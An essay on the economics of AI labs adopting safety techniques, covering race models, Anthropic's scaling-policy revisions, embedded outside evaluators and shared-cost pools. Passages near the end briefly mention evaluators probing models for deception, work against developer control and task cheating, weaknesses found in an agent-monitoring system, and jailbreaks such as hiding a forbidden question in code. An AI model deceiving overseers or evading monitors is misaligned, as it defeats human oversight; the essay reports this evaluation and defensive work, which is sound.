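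Adopting a safety technique can also be a stag hunt. Suppose the two labs split the debugging cost only if they adopt together, and only 80 in revenue is at stake. Adopting together then gives each lab 100, while holding out gives 80. A lab that adopts alone loses 80. Neither lab needs a subsidy, but each must be confident that the other will adopt too.

That confidence is hard to get when a lab can't see what its rival is running. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. A filter that one lab can quietly switch off would create a similar difficulty.

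### Learning from a rival's experiment

The two-lab game assumes that everyone knows the technique will work. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies what happens when firms are unsure. The paper is about releasing an AI product, but it includes the two behaviors that matter here: rushing ahead of a rival and waiting to learn from one.

In one model, two firms each have an AI technology that may be unsafe. A firm can release its technology in the first period, which reveals to everyone whether it is safe, or hold it back and run a private test, which catches some unsafe technologies but not all. If a technology turns out to be unsafe, the firm withdraws it after paying for part of the harm. The firms' technologies may be similar, so one firm's failure can suggest that the other's technology is unsafe too. A firm that releases a safe technology in the first period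 keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

Putting invented numbers into their formulas shows how a race to the bottom starts. Suppose a safe product earns $100 million per period, an unsafe one costs its maker $100 million, and there is a 55% chance that both firms' products are unsafe. Releasing immediately loses $10 million on average. Suppose also that the private test is perfect, so two firms acting together would certainly test first.

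But if the first to release keeps 80% of the market, being first is worth $13.5 million on average, which is the extra 30% of the market multiplied by the 45% chance that the product is safe. This outweighs the $10 million loss, so both firms release without testing. If the first firm keeps only 70%, being first is worth $9 million, and a firm will rush only if it expects its rival to rush, since the two would then share the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues attribute rushing in this case to fear of missing out. At 60%, both firms wait and test.

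Free riding appears when the test is less reliable. Suppose the chance that both products are unsafe is 60%, the test catches three-quarters of unsafe products, and the first to release keeps 60% of the market. A pioneer loses $20 million on average in the first period and makes $24 million in the second, so it nets $4 million. Its rival watches what happens, enters only if the product is safe, and makes $16 million. If both wait and rely on their tests, each makes about $7 million.

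So both labs wait. If one went first, their combined profit would rise from about $14 million to $20 million, but that lab would receive only $4 million of the total.

The argument about free riding carries over fairly well to safety techniques. The second lab learns whether a filter works, how many customers it annoys and which attacks defeat it, rather than whether a product is safe. The more alike the labs' models are, the more useful one lab's experience is to the others. Choi and colleagues suggest making the models less alike, because similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely. But similarity also makes one lab's safety fixes more likely to work elsewhere.

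Choi and colleagues' race to the bottom applies less well to safety techniques. Releasing a product early usually wins customers, while adopting an immature filter early may lose them. When the potential harm to society is very large, holding back the product is generally the better choice in their model, whereas adopting a useful filter early would reduce the harm. They also leave out how much each firm spends on making its technology safer, which they name as a subject for future research. Their model can therefore explain why labs wait for one another's results, but not how much any lab will invest in a safety technique.

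### More competitors, less safety?

In the two-lab game, a cautious lab loses customers to its rival. When the labs are racing for a single large prize, one lab's caution can also affect how hard the other competes.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, but leaves less for reducing the risk of catastrophe. As more firms join the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so the industry gets less safety from the same total budget.

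Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few competitors, a firm may spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk, and firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good on average. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm might as well try to win.

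In a crowded race, a lab given an unrestricted grant for safety may use it to develop AI faster. A grant that pays for a particular technique is safer, though the lab may still cut its own spending on that technique and use the savings elsewhere.

The model also gives a reason for one lab to go first. If a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its rivals should slow down too, because they have less need to hurry. In the two-lab game, by contrast, the rival earns another $150 million. Either result can hold, depending on what the labs are competing for. If they are competing for current customers, those who want fewer interruptions can switch this week. A lab racing toward a breakthrough several years away may feel less pressure to hurry if its main competitor slows down, provided it believes the competitor will keep its word.

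Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A lab that asks for regulation may therefore be both sincere about the danger and acting in its own interest.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors always make a race more dangerous. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025), one of the three economists who wrote the AGI study, found that danger arises with at least two competitors, but that adding more makes them less reckless. In that model, all the players end up equally reckless, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of recklessness can last. The two models represent the choice between speed and safety differently, so a government shouldn't merge labs or break them up based on either one.

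Some experimental evidence suggests that a lab's position in the race also matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on whether they were behind, what their opponent did and how the first round had gone. If labs behave similarly, those behind will be the last to accept a technique that slows them down, and they may need the most help or the closest supervision. But the race was short and simple, it left out harm to outsiders, and the patterns came from exploring the data rather than testing preregistered predictions.

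### Staying with the old standard

An industry can also delay a change because the first company to make it becomes incompatible with the rest. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Farrell and Saloner studied products that are more valuable when other people use compatible ones. When users move to a new standard gradually, the first to switch lose compatibility with the large group that hasn't moved. They bear a disproportionate share of this loss, which disappears once the others follow. Farrell and Saloner call the resulting delay excess inertia.

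Some safety techniques are harder to use when only one lab has adopted them. For example, a lab might start recording its AI agents' actions in a new format so that outside evaluators can check them. Until other labs use the format, evaluators may not build tools for it, and customers may have to adapt their own software for a single supplier. Agreeing on a common format would remove much of this disadvantage without a subsidy. A weapons filter doesn't have this problem because it blocks the same requests whether or not rival labs have compatible filters.

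Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite danger, excess momentum, in which users who move to a new standard may ignore the losses of those who stay with the old one. This is a reason not to standardize on an immature safety technique too early. If the industry had settled on Anthropic's first classifiers, for example, labs might have built their software and tests around a design that became outdated within a year.

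### When customers reward safety

Going first can be profitable if customers want the technique. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The example is a group of travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies will therefore pay more for a safer model, which gives the supplier a reason to build one.

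Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so each spends more than would maximize the industry's total profits. This contradicts the usual view that competition always reduces safety. But strong competition can reduce the agencies' profits so much that they invest less overall.

The supplier may still invest too little. Its work makes the model safer for every agency, but it bargains with each one over the price and receives only part of the value. Suppose the supplier has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription, and must quadruple its safety training to double the benefit to the agencies. If the agencies also do some safety training, Tsoy's formulas imply that the supplier does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would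 together pay for more, but they negotiate separately.

Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which more training data can steadily reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks. His main model also has only one supplier, so it can't show whether a safer lab would lose customers to a rival. The model applies best to techniques that protect the buyer, such as monitoring that stops an agent from deleting the buyer's files. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra for a filter against biological weapons, since the filter mostly protects strangers and the agency may notice it only when it blocks something harmless.

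Amodei sees some commercial value in learning to steer models reliably, and he says other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. Hopes for a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be safer, rest on cases like this. The case shows that a technique can spread without a law, but it doesn't show that the first lab earned back what it spent, because rivals that copy a method share its benefits. Amodei expects commercial competition to make safety work more difficult overall.

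In the two-lab game, even a modest reward from customers for safety can change the result. If customers worth $50 million switch to a lone adopter instead of leaving it, that lab makes $50 million and the one that waits loses $50 million. Both labs then adopt. Neither makes extra profit, because customers have no reason to switch once both labs have the technique, but the public gets the protection from both.

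## When one lab pays by itself

In the two-lab game, a lab that adopted a technique alone ended its first year $150 million worse off. Some labs adopt alone anyway. Their leaders may care about preventing harm, and they can also hope to earn back some of the money.

A lab that pays by itself can gain recruits, because researchers who worry about AI risk may choose a careful lab over one that offers higher salaries. Cautious customers, such as banks, may also prefer a supplier that lets outsiders check its safeguards.

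A lab that already follows a practice can also show legislators that the practice works. If they write it into law, that lab has little left to do, while its rivals have to catch up. The labs' voluntary safety frameworks became a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group.

The first lab to run an immature technique learns the technique's faults before anyone else. Publishing the fixes ends that advantage, though it improves the lab's reputation.

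### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped that these returns would also change how other labs behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which a careful lab shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push other labs to copy it. He stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

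The main market force he has in mind is recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. After a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

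The two-lab game gives a rough idea of how many researchers a lone adopter has to attract. Suppose a researcher is worth $5 million a year to whichever lab employs them. If adopting alone draws 30 researchers away from the rival, the adopter recovers its $150 million loss, and the rival loses the $150 million it gained by waiting. With more than 30, both labs do better by adopting. A fairly cheap technique could therefore spread if a few dozen researchers were willing to move. If the technique also delayed a release at a cost of $300 million, the lone adopter would need to attract 90 researchers to break even.

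The return also shrinks as the strategy succeeds, because once the rival has copied the practice, recruits no longer have that reason to prefer the first lab. To keep its advantage, a lab has to keep finding new practices to adopt first.

Amodei's account is hard to check because he names neither the practices nor the companies that copied them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise the practice to improve their chances, which would give the other company a false impression of how much recruits care. The mechanism also favors practices that job candidates can see, such as giving an outside evaluator a desk in the building. Few candidates can judge whether a weapons filter misses one attack in ten.

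Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low to make that worthwhile.

### What happened to Anthropic's scaling policy

The longest record of a lab going first comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework it introduced in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models gained dangerous capabilities. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level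 of capability.

The policy led Anthropic to activate new, stricter safeguards in May 2025, including its weapons classifiers. In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been able to do this alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The classifier figures published since then support that description, at least for running costs.

Rivals copied part of Anthropic's approach. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and notes that some companies have built classifiers against biological weapons. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own after eight months, in May 2024. The frameworks spread more widely than the classifiers did, and publishing a framework costs far less than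 running a classifier on every request.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 separates the safeguards the company plans to maintain whatever its rivals do from a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry. It also drops the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change.

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** The company had expected to know when a model became dangerous. But its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, and the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models come out before such studies finish.
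- **Little government action.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act. It found that policymakers were giving priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Some of the measures in the old policy might be impossible without collective action, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers.

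Only the third reason is mainly about what Anthropic could do. The other two explain why other companies and governments didn't follow its example. They justify dropping a promise only if keeping it alone does little good. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explicitly argues this, saying that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

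Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It changed the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, so the record can't show whether it would have accepted the larger sacrifice of pausing.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and on December 2, 2026, it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. The company has not restored its promise to pause, but in April it added a commitment to "strongly consider" pausing even where no specific commitment applies. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also disclose each redaction in the public version of a report.

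Anthropic kept the weapons filter through all these revisions. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will keep classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic therefore still pays by itself for a technique it knows it can afford, but has made its more expensive commitments depend on what other labs do.

### Promises that depend on competitors

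An appendix to the policy contains these conditional commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also address competitors in their frameworks, but in different ways. The table's wording for those two companies comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025.

| Lab | What has to be true | What the lab then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
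| Anthropic | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Matches or exceeds their protection, and delays if it must |
| Anthropic | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
| OpenAI | It has confirmed that another developer has a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own, if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the other developer |
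| Google DeepMind | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | May decide not to adopt its own, which it describes as recommendations for the industry |

OpenAI's clause allows it to do less, unlike Anthropic's, which are promises to do more. OpenAI sets the clearest conditions, and an outsider could check at least one of them, the public announcement. But a lab can meet the last condition by being only slightly more careful than the least careful developer. If every lab had this clause, one reckless company could lower the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest because it doesn't require an announcement or specify how many developers have to hold back.

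Anthropic's first two promises to delay don't cover what is probably the most likely case, a close competitor with weak safeguards. They apply only if Anthropic is clearly in the lead or its competitors are all careful. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Labs keep their strongest models secret, so "clear evidence" that no rival is close will be rare.

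The first promise may soon be tested. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at double its earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build. The day before, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. If Anthropic expects a highly capable model very soon, whether it must delay depends mainly on what it knows about its rivals.

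The third promise is useful to other labs. If one of them debugs a good safeguard first, Anthropic will try to adopt it too, so that lab needn't fear losing customers to Anthropic for long. If every lab made the same promise, going first would be less risky. But Anthropic has promised only to follow, after another lab has done the debugging.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic again went first when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished models. Amodei called on governments to require other frontier labs to do the same.

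OpenAI responded quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access on September 12, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company.

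The pledge therefore spread within days, and the practice followed about nine weeks later in a narrower form. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the pledge, but he praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

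At OpenAI, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, is looking for signs that models work against their developers' control. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

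METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI are the closest comparison because each has six people. Sizov (2026) describes METR's terms in a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) outlines Apollo's terms, and Mowshowitz quotes the ones on publication in more detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
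| Length | Continuing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to the agreed assessment |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
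| What the lab can remove | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model designs | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether it considers them justified | How they affect its conclusions |

The rule about staff conversations may matter most. If an engineer tells METR that a safety test was rushed, METR may be able to publish that. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo the same thing, Apollo would need to find its own proof or ask the company to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. Readers would get some warning, but less than the remark itself would give them.

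METR's published work shows that the difference is smaller in practice than it looks on paper. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), while the categories it had announced for the embedded team were much narrower. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers knew that they couldn't check the conclusions for themselves. They wouldn't have learned this from a company that removed evidence without saying so.

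OpenAI had also given outside researchers access before the November agreements. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses.

Altman's pledge came so soon after Amodei's that Anthropic's example very likely prompted it. The agreements that followed are harder to credit to that example, because OpenAI presented them as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between several AI companies and the government, and did not mention Altman's pledge. It is hard to tell from outside whether a lab is responding to a race to the top or to government pressure.

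### When one lab is enough

A lab can reasonably pay alone when the technique costs little compared with the lab's profits, protects people even if nobody else uses it, and is likely to become cheaper once the lab publishes its fixes. The weapons classifier meets the first and third conditions well, but it meets the second only in part, because an attacker blocked by one lab may find a rival without a filter.

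Embedded evaluators are better suited to a lab acting alone, because they can find faults there even if every other lab keeps them out. A long pause is poorly suited, because the lab falls further behind every week that its competitors keep going.

Anyone setting up such an arrangement should ask the lab to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what depends on their actions, as Anthropic now does. The lab should publish the faults it finds, unless that would help attackers, and promise notice before it weakens a safeguard. Anthropic commits only to publishing a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so the public may learn of a change too late to object. Ninety days' notice would give rivals, customers and legislators time to respond.

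### Objections to relying on volunteers

If only careful labs take on the burden of safeguards, less careful ones may take the lead. Anthropic used this argument to justify its own revision. The argument is convincing for a pause of several months, but a filter that adds about 1% to the computing bill is too cheap to change who leads. A lab that invokes the danger of falling behind should say how much a safeguard would slow it down. Anthropic has avoided saying this about its most demanding commitments, partly because it never fully defined them.

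A lab can also withdraw a voluntary measure whenever it likes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends Anthropic's revision by arguing that the company could always change its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the promise for protection. Karnofsky accepts that readers could easily get the impression that the commitments were binding.

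The same weakness affects embedded evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research center that hosts some of them. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports. METR can now publish more independently, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement. METR is a useful source of information, but it lacks a bank regulator's power to order a company to stop something.

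The first adopter is probably acting at least partly for its reputation, as skeptics may suspect, and the race to the top depends on that reward. The motive does no harm if the technique works, but it becomes a problem when a lab can get the same credit for a weaker version. OpenAI might get it if customers and recruits see only that it has embedded evaluators too. People can see the difference if both labs publish their terms, so the first lab has good reason to insist that its imitators do so.

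### Signs that a commitment is weakening

A lone commitment is more likely to shrink through small revisions than to end with an announcement. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of its policy's versions, so outsiders can look for most of these signs in its case:

- **A duty becomes an aim or a recommendation.** The promise to pause changed in this way in February 2026.
- **The lab redefines a threshold as it gets close.** Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July 2026. It then announced in November that it had met the threshold, so the changes didn't let it escape, but a lab that kept moving the line would deserve suspicion.
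- **Fewer people see the full evidence.** Version 3.0 gave all of Anthropic's staff with regular clearance the complete risk reports. Since July, the company has had to share them with only 200 employees, and the rest can receive a version with some redactions. Anthropic's reason is that some of the information is highly sensitive, which is plausible, but there are now fewer people who could object to a misleading public version.
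- **Evaluators' contracts end without replacements.** OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce last four months and six weeks. Whether the company renews them, and on what terms, will show more about its commitment than the launch did.
- **A goal disappears before the lab has met it.** Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps old versions of the company's public goals, which aren't binding. In October 2026, Anthropic removed a goal to find weaknesses in its weapons classifiers at least as well as its paid outside testers do, but only after reporting that it had met the goal almost three months early.
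- **The safeguard stays in place but catches less.** A lab can keep its filter and raise the threshold at which it blocks an answer, without changing a word of its policy. Only repeated testing by outsiders is likely to reveal this.

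## Sharing the cost through common tools and public money

A lab that won't pay the full cost of a technique may adopt it if other labs or a government pay part. How much this helps depends on which cost is keeping the lab from adopting the technique.

Labs can share anything that costs almost nothing to reuse once the first user has paid for it, such as test questions, the software that runs them and fixes for known attacks. Incident records become more useful when labs pool them, because each lab sees only the attacks on its own models.

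The running cost is harder to share because every lab has to run its filter on its own traffic, and lost sales are harder still. In the two-lab game, a debugging pool stopped working once a lab could win $250 million in revenue by holding out.

A pool can still lower the running cost by paying engineers to find a cheaper design. Large labs gain most from this, while small companies gain most from ready-made tools they can install without a specialist team.

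### The oil companies' containment system

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and the company took nearly three months to cap it. The industry already had a shared spill-response company, and much of its equipment was in use in the Gulf that summer. But that equipment could only clean up escaped oil, not stop a leak on the seabed.

Six days after BP capped the well, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell announced that they would build equipment to respond to future blowouts. They committed $1 billion to the initial costs, not including operation and maintenance, according to ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico* (2010). Each company would pay a quarter, according to McNulty's *Oil groups form $1bn spill response unit* (2010). They set up a nonprofit, the Marine Well Containment Company, to own and run the system.

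An interim system was ready in about seven months. Its main component is a capping stack, which fits on a leaking well and either shuts off the oil or sends it up to ships. Martin Massey, the company's chief executive, described the system to a House committee in April 2011, in his *Testimony on "Gulf of Mexico"*. It could process 60,000 barrels a day and work at 8,000 feet, 3,000 feet deeper than Macondo. BP and five other companies had joined by then, and the ten members had drilled about 70% of the Gulf's recent deepwater wells.

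The original $1 billion estimate seems to have been fair. In a July 2011 presentation, *Marine Well Containment Company*, Massey put the investment at more than $1 billion. That figure probably included money for a larger system still under construction.

Members also benefited before any other well blew out. Massey told the committee that the system met the government's containment rules and that companies relying on it had received new drilling permits. The pool was therefore worth joining even for a company that never expected a blowout. A lab gets no comparable benefit from a shared weapons filter unless a government requires one for releasing a model.

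Representative Edward Markey called the plan a positive step but said that the companies must also invest in preventing blowouts, as Claims Journal reported in *Big Oil Companies Plan $1 Billion Gulf Containment Project* (2010). Better prevention would have required each company to change how it drilled, whereas the companies could share a capping stack and store it until one was needed. AI labs may likewise be tempted to pool their incident reports without changing their own training methods.

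### How web encryption became free

A website needs a certificate, a digital file that vouches for its identity, before browsers will trust an encrypted connection to it. In 2015, the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic one. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install it, and they had to repeat the work when it expired. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) describe in *Let's Encrypt* how they and others replaced this with a free, automatic service.

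Let's Encrypt grew out of two projects. A group at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, was automating certificates, and a group at the browser maker Mozilla wanted to offer them for free. The groups joined forces in May 2013 and created a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run the service. Akamai, Cisco, Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation promised the first money in late 2014, and the service opened to the public in December 2015.

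Software on the website's server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, which the software can post at a particular address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the value there, it concludes that whoever requested the certificate controls the site, and issues it. The software installs the certificate and later renews it automatically. Automation also made the service more reliable. About a fifth of certificates used to expire before their owners renewed them, but only 2.9% of Let's Encrypt renewals came late.

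The service costs very little to run because no employee handles individual requests. *Let's Encrypt* reports that ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, when corporate sponsors provided 83% of its funding. By January 2019, the service had issued certificates for 223 million domain names.

Browsers loaded between 30% and 45% of pages over an encrypted connection in 2015, and between 72% and 95% in 2019. ISRG (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt now serves 762 million websites, and that in many parts of the world more than 95% of page loads are encrypted.

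Josh Aas, the executive director of Let's Encrypt, acknowledges that it was not the only cause of the rise in encryption. Browser makers began to warn users about unencrypted sites. Helme points out in *The encrypted web is coming* that encrypted sites could also rank higher in searches, load faster and use browser features such as location. No one can say how much of the rise would have happened without free certificates.

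Let's Encrypt also launched under unusually favorable conditions. By then, encryption added almost nothing to the computing a typical site needed, so price and inconvenience were the main obstacles left. Encryption also doesn't turn away legitimate visitors. A weapons filter that adds 1% to the computing bill comes close to encryption in how little computing it adds, but even a free filter will block some harmless questions.

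### Setting the terms

The founders of a pool must first agree on who contributes and how much. Equal shares suited four very large oil companies, and when the pool later had ten members, they also had equal shares and votes. But a tenth of $1 billion is $100 million, which is a lot for a small driller. JPT's *Cooperative Containment Groups* lists 13 other operators as members of Helix, a separate Gulf containment group, and the expense may be one reason they belonged to it.

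AI companies differ in size even more, so it makes more sense for them to contribute in proportion to their spending on inference. Suppose three companies with inference bills of $10 billion, $1.5 billion and $500 million want to raise $60 million. Equal shares of $20 million would cost the smallest company 4% of its bill and the largest 0.2%. Proportional shares would cost each company 0.5% of its bill, or $50 million, $7.5 million and $2.5 million. The largest company may then want more votes, and an auditor will have to check the spending figures because companies keep them private.

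The founders also have to decide **who owns the result**. Let's Encrypt's founders chose a nonprofit because it has no owners or profit motive and must be fairly open about its affairs, which they thought would keep it serving the public over the long term. Its large funders can still have seats on the board. The oil companies kept more control; Massey, for example, was on loan from ExxonMobil.

**Access for non-members** is a harder choice, because free access gives companies less reason to join, while excluding outsiders leaves the public less protected and may create competition law problems for the members. The oil companies let any operator in the Gulf pay for access one well at a time. Supplying software to another user costs almost nothing, so a pool should normally give its software away and charge only for help with installing it. Collections of working attacks are an exception,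 because criminals could use them.

Finally, **somebody has to maintain the tool**. The Marine Well Containment Company tests its capping stack every three months and, according to ExxonMobil, keeps equipment ready at two shore bases. About two-thirds of ISRG's budget goes to staff, mostly the engineers who look after the automated systems. Governments can help fund maintenance. ISRG reports that Germany's government-funded Sovereign Tech Agency gave Let's Encrypt €1 million to prepare for attacks by quantum computers. A founder who has money for the launch but not for maintenance in the third year should probably build something smaller.

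### What AI labs already share

The closest AI counterpart to Let's Encrypt is Inspect, free software for testing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released it in May 2024. Researchers use it to give a model a series of tasks, keep it in an isolated computing environment while it works, and score the results. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection has over 200 ready-made tests. AISI reported in June 2026 that other governments use Inspect and METR has built its own testing platform on it.

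Apollo Research's decision to switch to Inspect is better evidence than the number of contributors, because Apollo already had working software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a three-month trial and Apollo's worries that moving its old tests might take weeks, that new features might arrive more slowly, and that somebody else would make the big design decisions. Apollo switched anyway, partly because it expected Inspect to gain features that Apollo would have needed months to build.

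Inspect has therefore made it cheaper to test models, including for evaluators now working inside the labs. It doesn't make a weapons filter cheaper to run, and it can't stop a model from answering a dangerous question.

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The funders include several governments and charities, as well as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The company wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organization could make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support ideas from outside the large labs.

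This money pays for research, and no lab has to use the results. It may also be hard to rely on, which would make it difficult for a university to hire a research team for several years. In February 2026 the UK government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round was due to open. AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

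The labs pool money through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members pay fees and whose voting members each appoint one director. It collected $2.0 million in dues in the year to June 2024 and spent $1.03 million, according to a tax filing republished by the records site Siviq. If the four founders paid equally, each contributed $500,000. The Forum's spending that year was about 1% of what a lab with a $10 billion inference bill would pay to run the cheapest weapons filter, though its budget has probably grown since then.

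The Forum set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund pays independent researchers, and it chose the grants it announced in December 2025 from over 100 proposals. Like the Alignment Project, it pays for research and leaves adoption to the labs. The organization that first ran the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the Forum had to take over.

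The Forum has done more to reduce debugging costs through an agreement that lets members exchange information about threats and weaknesses. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum reported that members had shared security flaws, improved safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's safeguards). It said this had helped members protect their models, and that it planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside the Forum. If one lab finds that attackers can hide a forbidden question in computer code, for example, the others can fix the problem before someone uses it against them. But the Forum gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many faults the labs fixed or whether one member supplied most of the information.

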